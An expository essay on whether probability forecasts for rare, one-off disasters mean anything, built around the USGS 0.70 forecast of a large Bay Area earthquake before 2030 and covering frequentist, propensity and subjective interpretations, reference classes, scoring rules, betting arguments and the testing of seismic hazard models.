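# Probability forecasts for rare, one-off disasters: whether they mean anything, and whether they should guide preparation or decisions

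## What a disaster probability says

A probability forecast gives the probability that an event of a stated size will happen in a stated place and period. Weather services issue these forecasts for rain every day, and public bodies issue them for disasters such as great earthquakes, extreme floods and new pandemics. Engineers use them to write building codes, insurers use them to set premiums, and officials weigh them when drawing up budgets. Statisticians and philosophers disagree about what the probability means when the event will happen once in the period or not at all, and about what to do with it.

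The US Geological Survey published *Earthquake Probabilities in the San Francisco Bay Region* in October 1999, ten years after the Loma Prieta earthquake. The report put the probability of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater in the region before 2030 at 0.70, with an uncertainty of ±0.1. The region runs from Healdsburg in the north to Salinas in the south. The magnitude 6.7 earthquake that hit Northridge, near Los Angeles, in 1994 did 20 to 40 billion dollars of damage.

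It is hard to say what would make this forecast true or false. An earthquake in 2028 would also be consistent with a forecast of 0.40, and a forecast of 0.70 leaves a 0.30 chance of thirty quiet years. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0 or 1. The ±0.1 does not help, because it is one standard deviation of uncertainty about the probability, which nobody can observe. The statisticians Philip Stark and David Freedman conclude in *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?* (2009) that the standard interpretations of probability do not apply to this forecast.

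The region's last earthquake of that size was Loma Prieta in 1989, according to the broadcaster KQED, and none had followed by September 2026. If the 0.70 is spread evenly over the thirty years, the chance of getting that far without one was about 34 percent, so its absence is not very surprising. Seismologists have the same trouble with maps of expected shaking. When an earthquake shakes the ground harder than the map implied, the cause may be a deficient method, wrong inputs or bad luck, according to EARTH Magazine's *Assessing how well earthquake hazard maps work*.

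### Four numbers that share a name

Part of the confusion comes from the word "probability", which people use for at least four different things.

A historical rate is a count of past events divided by the years of record. For earthquakes of magnitude 6.7 or more in the Bay Area, USGS estimated 0.060 a year between 1850 and 1905, and between 0.011 and 0.017 a year in the decades from 1942 to 1998. Because there were too few earthquakes that large, USGS extrapolated these rates from counts of smaller ones (magnitude 5.5 and up in the older record, 3 and up in the newer), using the rule that earthquakes become roughly eight to ten times rarer with each step up of one magnitude. "Rates are not probabilities," Stark writes in *P-values, Probability, Priors, Rabbits, Quantifauxcation, and Cargo-Cult Statistics*. Turning a rate into a probability requires assuming that the coming years will resemble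 the counted ones.

A long-term probability comes from a model of the process that produces the events. The Pacific Plate slides past the North American Plate by 36 to 43 millimetres a year, and over centuries, slip on the faults has to match that motion. The USGS working group built many combinations of possible ruptures, discarded the roughly 40 percent that violated this limit, and kept 2,000. These gave an average earthquake rate over thousands of years. If earthquakes arrive at random at that constant rate, the probability for any thirty-year period is 0.60, whether it starts in 2000 or 2100.

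A short-term probability, such as the chance of rain tomorrow, changes as new data come in. Forecasters revise the chance of a flood as rain falls upstream, and seismologists raise the chance of further shocks just after a large one, then lower it day by day. The Bay Area forecast is a little like this, because some of its models account for when each fault last broke and how an earthquake shifts strain onto the faults around it. The group treated the 1989 earthquake as setting one stretch of the San Andreas Fault back by 60 years and moving the next stretch forward by five. These models gave a probability of 0.73 without the shifts in strain and 0.68 with them.

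The last kind is a judgment by experts or forecasters. In *On Individual Risk*, a survey of what a probability for a single case might mean, Dawid (2018) recalls that President Obama called the intelligence before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's house a "55/45 situation". That figure was not based on data about similar houses.

The published 0.70 draws on all of these. Fifteen experts weighted each model's results by how well they judged it suited each stretch of fault. The weights mattered a good deal on the San Andreas Fault, where one model gave 0.30, the others gave between 0.14 and 0.18, and the weighted result was 0.21. The group also used past seismicity to estimate a further probability of 0.09 for earthquakes on faults it had not modelled.

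### Return periods

Hydrologists often state a long-term probability as a return period, which is the average time between events of at least a given size. If the yearly probability is constant, the return period equals one divided by that probability. A "100-year flood" is a flood level that a river has a 1 percent chance of reaching or exceeding in any year, and such floods do not occur at regular intervals.

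If a 100-year flood has a constant 1 percent chance each year and the years are independent, the chance of going thirty years without one is 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent. The chance of at least one in thirty years, the length of many mortgages, is therefore 26 percent. Over 100 years it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. So 37 percent of centuries would pass without a 100-year flood, and about 26 percent would have two or more. Because the years are independent, a flood in one year doesn't change the 1 percent chance for the next.

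The same calculation can also convert a probability over many years into an annual one. A probability of 0.70 over thirty years corresponds to a constant chance of about 3.9 percent a year, or a return period of about 25 years.

Both conditions can fail, and then the return period alone no longer determines the probability. USGS's *Calculating the Earthquake Odds* describes a fault that accumulates one inch of strain a year and releases 100 inches in each earthquake, so it must average one earthquake every 100 years. If an earthquake is equally likely at any time, the chance is 1 percent each year. If earthquakes came at perfectly regular intervals, the chance would be zero for 99 years and 100 percent in the hundredth. Real faults lie somewhere between, and much of the work in the 1999 forecast went into deciding where.

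### What the number could be a measure of

On the frequency interpretation, a probability is the share of cases with a given outcome in a long run of trials under similar conditions. A fair coin has a probability of one half for heads because about half of a long series of tosses come up heads. Dawid calls such views "groupist" because they assign the probability to the series. The Bay Area between 2000 and 2030 is a single trial, like a coin tossed only once, whose frequency of heads is either 0 or 1 whatever its bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains this difficulty, known as the problem of the single case. To keep the 0.70, a frequentist has to name a series for it. The series could be many thirty-year windows, in the Bay Area or similar places, or imagined reruns of the Earth's whole history, which Dawid finds closer to science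 fiction than to science.

On the propensity interpretation, a probability is a physical tendency of a particular set-up to produce an outcome, much as fragility is a tendency of glass to break. A radium atom has a certain chance of decaying this year regardless of what anyone knows or believes. On this view a single event can have its own probability, and 0.70 would describe the Bay Area's faults as they stood at the start of 2000. But seismologists can't observe this tendency directly, so they have to infer it from past earthquakes and models. And if the strain in the rock had already determined when the next fault would break, the propensity was 0 or 1 all along.

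On the degree-of-belief view, a probability measures how strongly a person expects an event, given their evidence. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed this view in the 1920s and 1930s, tied belief to betting. Someone who believes to degree 0.70 that the earthquake will happen thinks 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does. The probability therefore depends on the person and what they know at the time, so two seismologists can hold 0.60 and 0.80 without either having made a mistake in reasoning. Each must still follow the rules of probability (someone who gives an earthquake 0.70 must give no earthquake 0.30), but the view's strictest supporters add only a rule for learning from new evidence. That permits some very strange opinions, and many supporters want a further requirement that ties probabilities to the facts.

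Later revisions of the Bay Area figure fit different views. USGS's *Summary of Earthquake Probabilities in the San Francisco Bay Region* lowered it to 62 percent for the years 2003 to 2032, with 95 percent bounds of 37 and 87 percent. The faults had hardly changed in three years. The figure changed mainly because the group had added several models to cover disagreement about the "stress shadow", the region-wide drop in strain that followed the great earthquake of 1906. Some members thought the shadow still lay over the region, and others thought it was lifting or had gone. That revision looks like a change in belief. Aagaard, Blair and colleagues (2016), in *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043*, gave 72 percent, and in 2026 USGS recalculated the figure at the request of the *San Francisco Chronicle* and got 74.1 percent. The Inertia reported that this last rise was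 due to the years that had passed without a major earthquake, which on the models' assumptions is a physical change in the ground.

### Choosing the cases and grading the forecast

Estimating a probability from past cases requires choosing which cases to count, and the chosen group is called the event's reference class. The Bay Area's earthquake record can be divided into several reference classes, which give different probabilities of at least one large earthquake in the thirty years after 2000, assuming earthquakes occur at random at a constant rate. From 1850 to 1877, the estimated rate was 0.040 large earthquakes a year, which implies a 70 percent probability. From 1878 to 1905, it was 0.080, which implies 91 percent. The estimates for 1942 to 1998 average about 0.014, which implies 35 percent.

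All three classes cover the same faults and earthquakes of the same size, and it is a coincidence that one of them reproduces the published 0.70. Someone who thinks the 1906 earthquake is still suppressing earthquakes on these faults will choose the recent decades, while someone who thinks its effect has worn off will choose the nineteenth century. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, observes that the right class seems to depend on all the relevant evidence, and that it is unclear what counts as relevant without appealing to probabilities. The USGS model avoids the choice in part by averaging over the whole cycle of strain and release, and its long-term rate falls between the high rate before 1906 and the low rate after.

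Past cases can also be used to grade a forecaster once their outcomes are known. Ramsey asked how strongly a person should believe that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, and answered that the belief should generally equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Calibration applies this idea to forecasts by comparing stated probabilities with outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 10 percent of the events they give a 10 percent probability happen. The invented figures below are for a forecaster who has made 140 forecasts.

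| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 50 | 5 | 10 percent |
| 30 percent | 40 | 12 | 30 percent |
| 70 percent | 30 | 18 | 60 percent |
| 90 percent | 20 | 18 | 90 percent |

This forecaster is well calibrated except at 70 percent, where 21 of 30 events were expected and 18 happened. Chance could easily produce a shortfall of three in thirty, so even this row is weak evidence of poor calibration. The Bay Area forecast could be counted in this row, but only alongside other forecasts of 70 percent, and choosing those means choosing a reference class again. A well-calibrated forecast can also be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every evening is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

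A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The most common is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. For example, USGS forecast a probability of 0.70, while a rival who gives more weight to the quiet decades might say 0.35. USGS would score 0.09 and the rival 0.42 if a large earthquake struck before 2030, but 0.49 and 0.12 if none did.

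Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event really has a 70 percent chance, a forecast of 0.70 scores 0.21 on average, while 0.50 and 0.90 both score 0.25, so shading the number in either direction worsens the average score. But after a single outcome, the rival may score better than USGS even if its forecast was less well founded.

### What "unique" can mean

People who doubt these probabilities often say that the events are unique, but "unique" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes events that have not been repeated from events that could not be, such as a particular presidential election. Slightly finer distinctions are useful for disasters.

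Sometimes there is no record of the event ever happening. No single earthquake since 1776 has ruptured the whole Hayward and Rodgers Creek fault system. The 1999 model includes one, of about magnitude 7.4, roughly every 4,400 years. Nobody proposes using the historical rate, which would be zero.

Other events have happened, but too few times to estimate their frequency with confidence. Geologists who dug a trench across the Hayward Fault at El Cerrito found signs of four to seven large earthquakes in 2,200 years. The average gap is therefore about 310 to 550 years, a wide range for setting insurance premiums, though more trenches would narrow it.

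A longer record of past events would not help with disasters whose conditions will not recur. It can even mislead, since its oldest entries describe a system that no longer exists. Air travel and vaccines would affect a new pandemic, but they did not affect the influenza of 1918. A river with new dams and paved-over banks no longer floods quite as it did when the old gauges measured it. The Bay Area will pass only once through the thirty years that began in 2000, 94 years after the 1906 earthquake.

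The numbers are used despite such doubts. USGS described its 2003 figures as a basis for insurance premiums, building codes and spending on stronger structures. That leaves two questions. The first is whether the number means anything, in the sense that some fact about the faults, a long run of cases or the forecasters' evidence makes 0.70 a better answer than 0.35. The second is whether people may use it only to build and stockpile steadily over decades, or also to take a single costly step when it crosses a set level. Answering one question does not settle the other, since a mayor might doubt that 0.70 means anything precise and still reinforce the schools, or accept the figure in full and refuse to order an evacuation based on it.

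## The case that these numbers have no clear meaning

The main argument against giving a great disaster a probability has three steps:

1. A probability is the frequency that an outcome settles at when similar conditions recur many times.
2. A great disaster depends on the state of a complex system at one moment, and that state will not recur.
3. So there is no frequency for the disaster's probability to equal, and a figure such as 0.70 for a large Bay Area earthquake before 2030 does not measure anything.

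The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who thinks the number has a clear meaning has to reject one of them. Better data on the faults would not help, because the problem is the lack of repetition.

### Von Mises on single cases

In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a 1940 address, the mathematician Richard von Mises limited the theory of probability to repeated events and large populations. He based it on an endless sequence of observations, which he called a kollektiv. As the sequence grows, the share of each result must approach a fixed limit. Picking out some of the observations with a rule that uses only earlier results must not change that limit, so no gambling system can beat the sequence. The limit is the probability of that result in that kollektiv.

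One of von Mises's examples is a large group of healthy 40-year-old men. An observer writes down a one for each man who reaches 41 and a zero for each who dies first, and the share of ones settles down as the list grows. That share describes the whole list, not any one man on it. The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe reports that von Mises thought it "utter nonsense" to speak of the probability that a particular Mr X will die next year. Von Mises also would not put a probability on whether Napoleon was a real person or a solar myth. He accepted that people use the word "probable" in such cases, as they use "energy" outside physics, but he did not think his theory had to cover them.

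Bay Area earthquakes are hard to treat as a kollektiv. A seismologist could list the largest earthquake in each thirty-year window over many thousands of years, and the share of windows that reached magnitude 6.7 might well settle to a stable value. But if a great earthquake suppresses later ones for decades, as the 1906 earthquake seems to have done, the share will be lower among windows that come just after a great earthquake. Selecting only those windows changes the share, so the list is not a kollektiv. The seismologist could repair it by keeping only windows that start with the faults in the same state of strain as in 2000, but the written record has only one, the window now under way.

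### Vervoort's restatement

Critics objected that no real sequence is endless. Von Mises replied that no real straight line is endless either, yet geometry assumes infinite lines. The philosopher Louis Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, avoids the dispute by dropping the endless sequence, along with the rule about gambling systems. Under his definition, an outcome has a probability only if an experiment or observation can be repeated under the same conditions and the share of cases with that outcome then stays within a stated margin of a fixed number. The margin typically shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, so a hundred times as many repetitions make it ten times smaller.

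Frequencies do not always stabilize, even in a laboratory. Physicists have made a small oil droplet bounce across a vibrating film of oil and measured the probability that it crosses a given region by counting its passes. The frequencies stabilize only within narrow ranges of vibration, droplet size and viscosity, which took the physicists weeks, months or possibly years to find. Outside those ranges the droplet moves erratically or disappears into the film. Vervoort remarks that a newcomer could work on the problem for weeks and conclude that the system has no probabilities.

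Most things people want to forecast are less orderly than a droplet. The number of patients in a hospital ward varies from day to day, and a new vaccine can change the pattern while someone is still counting. Vervoort calls the ratios calculated from such counts "quasi-probabilities". They may help a manager decide how many doctors to appoint, but they are likely to be imprecise and unstable. His extreme example is a dictator starting a world war. Nobody can repeat that event under any conditions, so he holds that it makes no sense to give it a probability, though people may speak of a subjective "likelihood".

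His version is still more generous than von Mises's. Rain forecasts pass, because forecasters have records of many past days similar enough to today, and the climate has changed slowly enough for the frequencies to stay accurate enough to use. A probability can even pass without any direct count, if the theory behind it has done well on other tests. Physicists accepted the formula for the speeds of gas molecules before they could measure the speeds of single molecules, because it correctly predicted quantities they could measure. Seismologists could defend a probability for a great earthquake in the same way, if the model behind it had passed enough tests on smaller ones. Seismologists would have to determine whether it has, because a definition of probability can't settle that.

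The seismologist Vladimir Kossobokov writes in *Deception points of earthquake probability models* (2006) that, on the objectivist view of probability, an adequate probability claim needs a long series of yes-or-no results from tests of the forecasting method. This is easier to meet than a demand for repeated earthquakes, since one method can make forecasts for many places. But with thirty-year forecasts, each place supplies only about three results a century.

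### Other interpretations of the Bay Area forecast

Someone who rejects the frequency interpretation can reject the argument's first premise, but would then need to give the 0.70 another meaning. Stark and Freedman went through the candidate interpretations in *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?*, first published in 2003.

The oldest interpretation of probability counts equally likely cases. A die's symmetry gives nobody a reason to favour one face over another, but a fault system has no such symmetry. "Earthquake" and "no earthquake" do not each have a probability of one half just because there are two outcomes. The frequency interpretation would require repeating the years 2000 to 2030 many times. The degree-of-belief interpretation does allow a probability for a single event, but the forecast then describes the forecasters' beliefs rather than the fault itself, and other people may reasonably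 ask why they should share those beliefs.

Stark and Freedman preferred to treat the probability as a quantity inside a mathematical model, which is informative about the world only to the extent that the model has been checked against it. The Bay Area has had too few large earthquakes to check the model thoroughly. Its parts are also hard to check separately, because it mixes geological maps, rules of thumb, expert opinion, physical models and simulations. Stark and Freedman judged both the 0.70 probability and its ±0.1 uncertainty to be shaky, and they advised people to prepare for earthquakes without relying on the number.

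The weakest part of their critique is the argument against degrees of belief. The 0.70 already reflects belief through the experts' weights, and a belief that responds to evidence has some value. It is still fair to complain that readers can't tell how much of the figure is opinion.

### Rates, probabilities and rabbits

Stark (2022) argues in *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain* that the mistake is treating a rate as a probability. If you are in a group of 100 people and one of them will die next year, 1 percent seems a natural answer to the question of how likely it is to be you. If instead one of the 100 is named Philip, asking for the chance that it is you seems silly, even though the rate is also one in a hundred.

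Whether the rate of deaths is also a probability depends on how the person who dies is chosen. If a gunman shoots the tallest member of the group, nothing is random, because each member either is the tallest or is not. If the members draw straws and he shoots whoever gets the short one, the rate is the same, but each member has a 1 percent probability of dying. Similarly, a sequence that alternates heads and tails forever is half heads, but nobody needs to toss a coin to produce it.

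Stark credits Freedman with the principle that nobody can pull a rabbit from a hat unless someone has already put one in it. Likewise, if a calculation starts with rates and ends with probabilities, somebody has assumed randomness along the way. In its Bay Area forecast, the USGS working group calculated an average rate of earthquakes from the speed of the plates, which requires no assumption of randomness. It got a long-term probability of 0.60 for any thirty years only by also assuming that earthquakes arrive at random at that rate. Simulating the model a million times would not justify that assumption, because a simulation only works out what its assumptions imply.

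Stark finds several errors in the simplest way to get a probability from past earthquakes, which is to turn "one magnitude 8 earthquake a century" into "a 1 percent chance each year". This assumes that a random process produced the earthquakes and that the process is uniform, although earthquakes cluster in space and time. It also treats the historical rate as the probability, when the rate is at best an estimate of it. In a 1989 passage that Stark quotes, the hydrologist Vít Klemeš made the same complaint about floods. He called automatically treating past frequencies as present probabilities the "greatest plague" of statistical hydrology.

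The rabbit principle helps us find out where a probability came from. It doesn't show that the probability is meaningless, because every probability calculation has to start from some assumption about probability. Vervoort recalls von Mises's maxim for this, "Probability in, probability out". Even a coin toss is not strictly random, since someone who knew the coin's exact speed and spin could work out how it would land. Stark accepts modelling it as random because the model makes predictions that people can check.

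A tossed coin lands with the same side up as it started about 51 percent of the time, rather than the textbook 50 percent, and it takes something like 10,000 tosses to detect a difference that small. Nobody draws lots to decide which 40-year-olds will die, but life insurers can compare their tables with the deaths every year. Nobody can check a thirty-year forecast for one region in a comparable way, so the valid objection is that such forecasts can't be tested, not that disasters don't happen by random draw.

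Stark also quotes the statistician Lucien Le Cam, who argued that people lose information when they put every kind of doubt on one scale. When someone gives an event a probability of one half, they may have no information about it, they may not have bothered to think, or the event may depend on the toss of a fair coin, and nobody can tell which from the number.

### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people can measure the odds, either by calculation, as with dice, or by counting similar cases. A champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst, but if a nearly constant share bursts every year, the loss is an ordinary cost of the business. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where there is no valid way to group the instances, and he thought most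 business decisions were like that. He held that business people still form estimates in these cases, and often also a view of how far to trust them.

John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), held that a probability is a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and that it often has no numerical value. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he argued, rain may be neither more likely than not, less likely than not, nor as likely as not. In a 1937 article, he wrote that there was no basis for calculating the probability of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years: "We simply do not know." But he treated uncertainty as a matter of degree in the same article, describing life expectancy as only slightly uncertain and the weather as only moderately so.

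A 1978 *Nature* editorial, which Stark quotes, made a similar distinction for disasters. Lord Rothschild had proposed on British television that people should have a single table of risks, so that they could compare the risk of dying in a car accident with the risk of guerrillas taking over the nuclear reactor next door. The editors answered that the first figure comes from counting past accidents, while the second depends on a theory of terrorism, which is open to conjecture.

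A large Bay Area earthquake does not fit clearly into either category. Unlike reactor seizures, large earthquakes have left a record, so people can count them. But there are far fewer of them than a champagne maker has bottles, and seismologists disagree about how to group them.

### Everything is unique

The argument's second premise is that a great disaster depends on conditions that will not recur. But the same is true of every event if it is described in enough detail.

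Von Mises used a version of this to argue that one man's probability of living another year has no meaning. The philosopher C. D. Broad (1937), who reported the argument in a critical notice of von Mises's work, thought it was really about a different point. A 40-year-old Mr Smith is an English man, an English human being and a European human being. The share of 40-year-olds who live to 41 is different in each class, so it is unclear which class should give his probability. Narrowing the class by his job, his parents' health and the cough he had last month soon leaves only Mr Smith in it. Tomorrow's weather is also unique, since the atmosphere never returns to exactly the same state. If an unrepeatable state is enough to rule out a probability, it rules out the probabilities used in life insurance and rain forecasts as well as those in earthquake forecasts.

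The insurance company can reply that it needs only the death rate of the whole pool, not Mr Smith's own chance of dying. But the pool it insured in 1937 was also a one-off, with a particular influenza season and a war ahead of it. Mr Smith also cares about his own chance of dying when he decides whether to buy a policy.

The physicist D. M. Appleby, in *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing*, generalises from cases like Mr Smith's, arguing that every probability becomes a single-case probability when someone uses it. Suppose a patient learns that an operation has a certain probability of causing irreversible brain damage. The patient will have the operation once or not at all, so the number is useful only if it applies to that one operation.

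Frequentists usually answer that a probability predicts only what will happen in a long series. Appleby points out that a long series is itself a single case. If someone tosses a fair coin 10,000 times, the chance that the share of heads falls outside 48 to 52 percent is about 1 in 16,000. (Appleby gives roughly one in a million, which is too low but doesn't affect the point.) Anyone who predicts that the share will fall inside that range is relying on a small probability to be confident about one event, the run of 10,000 tosses.

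He also thinks the phrase "similar conditions" hides a single-case probability. To estimate a coin's probability of heads from a frequency, an experimenter has to standardise the toss so that the probability is the same each time, which presupposes that each toss has a probability. Vervoort gets around this by defining similarity by results, so that conditions count as the same if people who follow the same written protocol keep getting the same frequencies. This works for coins, but nobody can run such a protocol for great disasters, so the test can't show whether two situations were similar enough.

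But Appleby's patient is better off than a mayor with an earthquake forecast, because surgeons can base their number on a record of many operations, and the patient only has to decide whether to apply it. Someone who must act once may need a probability for that single case, but that does not mean they have one.

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that people who reject the frequency interpretation still face the question about Mr Smith. Those who count equally possible cases have to decide what the cases are. Those who believe in propensities have to say what kind of set-up has the tendency, for example the Bay Area as it stood in 2000 or any fault system of that type. Those who match their beliefs to proportions, as Ramsey did with yellow toadstools, have to choose between the proportion for yellow toadstools and the one for toadstools in this wood. Hájek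 allows that some versions of these views avoid the problem, such as a degree-of-belief view that permits any consistent opinion, but they do so by leaving unclear why anyone should be guided by the number.

Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. He responds to a proposal that doctors should interpret a patient's probability as a degree of belief, and argues that they would still have to decide which objective considerations should shape that belief.

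Hájek's remedy is to treat every probability as relative to some condition, so that the probability from each class correctly answers a different question. Vervoort says much the same. Bob, who knows only that one bus passes each hour, thinks the chance that it will come in the next five minutes is 5 in 60. Alice can see the bus from a tower and is nearly certain that it will. On Vervoort's account they do not disagree, because they are observing under different conditions. The 35, 70 and 91 percent from different stretches of the Bay Area's record would then be answers to different questions. That removes the contradiction, but a mayor deciding whether to reinforce the schools still has to pick one of the figures, and Hájek concedes that this part of the problem remains.

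### Similarity as a matter of degree

Defenders of the frequency interpretation can answer the point about uniqueness by saying that cases need only be similar, not identical. Coin tosses are nearly interchangeable, while two days with much the same pressure map differ in many ways. But forecasters have many such days to count, and the share with rain is fairly steady. Vervoort's margin gives a rough measure of how well a set of cases supports a probability, since it is wide when the cases are few or unlike each other. How narrow the margin needs to be depends on how people will use the probability.

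Suppose that the true probability of a large earthquake in the Bay Area in a thirty-year window is 0.70 and that the windows are independent. After *n* windows, the share that had a large earthquake has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*). Reducing this to the forecast's published ±0.1 takes 21 windows, or 630 years, and the faults have to behave the same way throughout. The historical record that USGS counted starts in 1850, which gives five windows before 2000 and a standard deviation of about 0.2. The record also shows very different rates of large earthquakes in different periods, so the faults do not seem to have behaved the same way throughout. A seismologist who only counted large earthquakes might be unable to narrow the probability further than between a third and nine-tenths.

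USGS got a narrower margin by including plate motion, counts of small earthquakes and expert weights. This is reasonable, and Vervoort's example of the gas molecules suggests it can work. But the added precision is only as reliable as the models that connect this evidence to large earthquakes.

Because similarity is a matter of degree, being a one-off cannot be enough to deprive an event of a probability. Otherwise, tomorrow's rain would not have one. The argument does support the weaker claim that anyone who publishes a probability as a measurement should be able to name the comparable cases behind it, or a model that has passed relevant tests, and should give a margin of error as wide as those cases or tests require.

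Flood probabilities for a river with a long record can meet this demand, though less well as dams and paving change the river. The 0.70 for the Bay Area meets it in part, and the ±0.1 is believable only if the models are. A dictator's decision to start a world war has no set of comparable cases and no tested model, so any probability for it can only be a degree of belief.

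## The case that one-off events can carry a meaningful probability

De Finetti would have agreed that the 0.70 is not a property of the Bay Area's faults. He wrote in *Theory of Probability* that "probability does not exist," meaning that it exists only in the mind of someone who is unsure. On the view he shared with Ramsey, a probability of 0.70 means that 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the earthquake comes. Such a ticket has a clear meaning even for a one-off event, provided the buyer and seller can tell afterwards whether it happened, as they could with the dictator's world war.

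### The betting argument

If a probability is only a personal price, it might seem that any number will do. The betting argument shows that some sets of numbers are faulty whoever holds them. It takes a fair price to be one at which someone would sell a ticket as willingly as buy it. Imagine that in 2000 a woman called Anna sets these prices:

- 40 cents for a ticket that pays if the next large Bay Area earthquake comes in 2000–2014
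- 20 cents for a ticket that pays if it comes in 2015–2029
- 70 cents for a ticket that pays if at least one large earthquake comes in 2000–2029

None of these prices looks odd by itself. But a bookmaker can sell Anna the 70-cent ticket and buy the other two from her for a total of 60 cents, which leaves her 10 cents down. If a large earthquake comes in either half of the period, she collects a dollar on the ticket she bought and pays out a dollar on one of those she sold. If none comes, no ticket pays. She loses 10 cents either way, and the bookmaker can guarantee this without knowing anything about earthquakes.

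Anna has priced the same event twice, once whole and once in two parts, and the prices don't match. If she had priced the whole at 50 cents, the bookmaker would have made the opposite trades and still won 10 cents. De Finetti proved that any prices that break the rules of probability expose the person who sets them to a guaranteed loss of this kind. Prices that obey the rules, which philosophers call coherent, don't expose anyone to such a loss.

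### Learning from other cases

Anna could be coherent and still ignore every earthquake on record. De Finetti linked belief to past records through exchangeability. Someone judges a set of cases exchangeable if the order of the results makes no difference to the probability they assign. For example, they would think any seven of ten similar regions as likely as any other seven to be the ones that have a large earthquake. They don't have to believe the regions are identical, only that they know of no relevant difference between them. The seismologist Warner Marzocchi illustrates this in *Some thoughts on the testing of seismic hazard models* (2023) with a row of squares and circles in various colours. We can define a long-run share of squares as long as the colours are irrelevant or nobody knows that they matter.

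De Finetti's theorem covers sequences of exchangeable cases that could go on without end. Anyone who judges a sequence exchangeable must have the same beliefs about it as someone who thinks that each case is an independent draw with a fixed but unknown frequency *f*. The probability they give to a particular sequence with *k* events in *N* cases is

∫ *f*ᵏ(1 − *f*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ *p*(*f*) d*f*

where *p*(*f*) is their opinion about the frequency before they see any cases. Each new case changes that opinion, and so changes their probability for the next one.

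Suppose one person starts out thinking every value of *f* equally likely. A sceptic starts out with the opinion of someone who has already seen about ten cases, only one of which had an earthquake. Their probabilities for the next case then develop like this:

| Evidence so far | Open-minded person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 7 events in 10 cases | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 70 in 100 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
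| 700 in 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

People's starting estimates of a probability still matter a lot after ten cases, though they hardly matter after a thousand. For great disasters, there are usually about ten past cases or fewer.

Exchangeability can also give a probability for something that has never happened. If a river's yearly peaks are equally likely to come in any order, the highest of 100 peaks is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 years. So after 99 years of measurements, the river has a 1 percent chance of setting a new record next year, ignoring ties. *Bayesian Forecasting of Extreme Values in an Exchangeable Sequence* addresses the harder question of how large the new record would be.

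Past flood records become a less reliable guide once a dam is built or a catchment is paved. When past data are not enough, the decision analyst Warner North recommends in *Reflections on Planning and Analysis for Extreme Events* (2002) breaking an event into steps and giving each a probability that depends on the steps before it. In the 1970s, he worked on the probability that NASA's Viking spacecraft would contaminate Mars with microbes from Earth. The steps were the landing, the release of microbes, their transport to a hospitable place and their reproduction there. Nobody had a record of contaminated planets, but North notes that some steps in such a chain may have good data, while others need expert judgment.

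Exchangeability does not remove the reference class problem, since someone still has to judge whether the thirty years after a great earthquake are exchangeable with any other thirty years.

### How data can reject a model of singular events

Marzocchi and Thomas Jordan, also a seismologist, built a testing method on this idea. *Experimental Concepts for Testing Seismic Hazard Models* (Marzocchi and Jordan, 2015) responds to the criticism that hazard models are unscientific because they use expert weights. Critics argue that nobody can measure subjective opinion, so nobody can test the models against data.

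*Testing for ontological errors in probabilistic forecasting models of natural systems* (2014) argues that seismologists should specify an "experimental concept", a collection of past and future data that they judge exchangeable once they have taken certain factors into account. One example is a yearly record of whether the shaking at a site exceeded a given level. Each earthquake behind the record is a singular event, but by de Finetti's theorem the years in which shaking exceeded that level have a well-defined long-run frequency. A model's prediction of that frequency can therefore be wrong, however much opinion went into the model.

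The method separates three kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory variability is the chance variation that remains even if the long-run frequency is known. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about what that frequency is. Ontological error means that the true frequency lies outside the range the model allows.

Suppose that experts consider 100 sites, far enough apart to treat as independent, and estimate each site's chance of severe shaking in 50 years. Their estimates run from 5 to 20 percent and average 10 percent. If 25 sites have severe shaking, the average fails badly, since a true chance of 10 percent would produce 25 or more less than once in 70,000 trials. But a true chance of 20 percent would do so about 13 percent of the time, and some of the experts allowed for that. The model as a whole survives. If 40 sites have severe shaking, even 20 percent is not credible, and the data reject the model.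 (A full test would also weight each frequency by how much confidence the experts had in it.)

This lets a margin such as the Bay Area's ±0.1 describe uncertainty about the frequency in a stated collection of cases. Marzocchi notes that the strictest subjectivists see little point in such a test. They assume that every model is wrong and would rather compare how well different models perform.

His slides on Italy's hazard maps do both. He and his colleagues used recording stations at least 30 kilometres apart and counted how many had recorded shaking above a given level in the last 30 years. The counts were consistent with the newer map, MPS19. For shaking with a return period of 50 years, the counts were 65 to 111 times as probable under MPS19 as under the older map, depending on which stations he included. For a return period of 475 years, the two maps did about equally well. A site has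 roughly a 45 percent chance of exceeding its 50-year level in 30 years but only a 6 percent chance of exceeding its 475-year level, so the data provide much less evidence about the rarer shaking.

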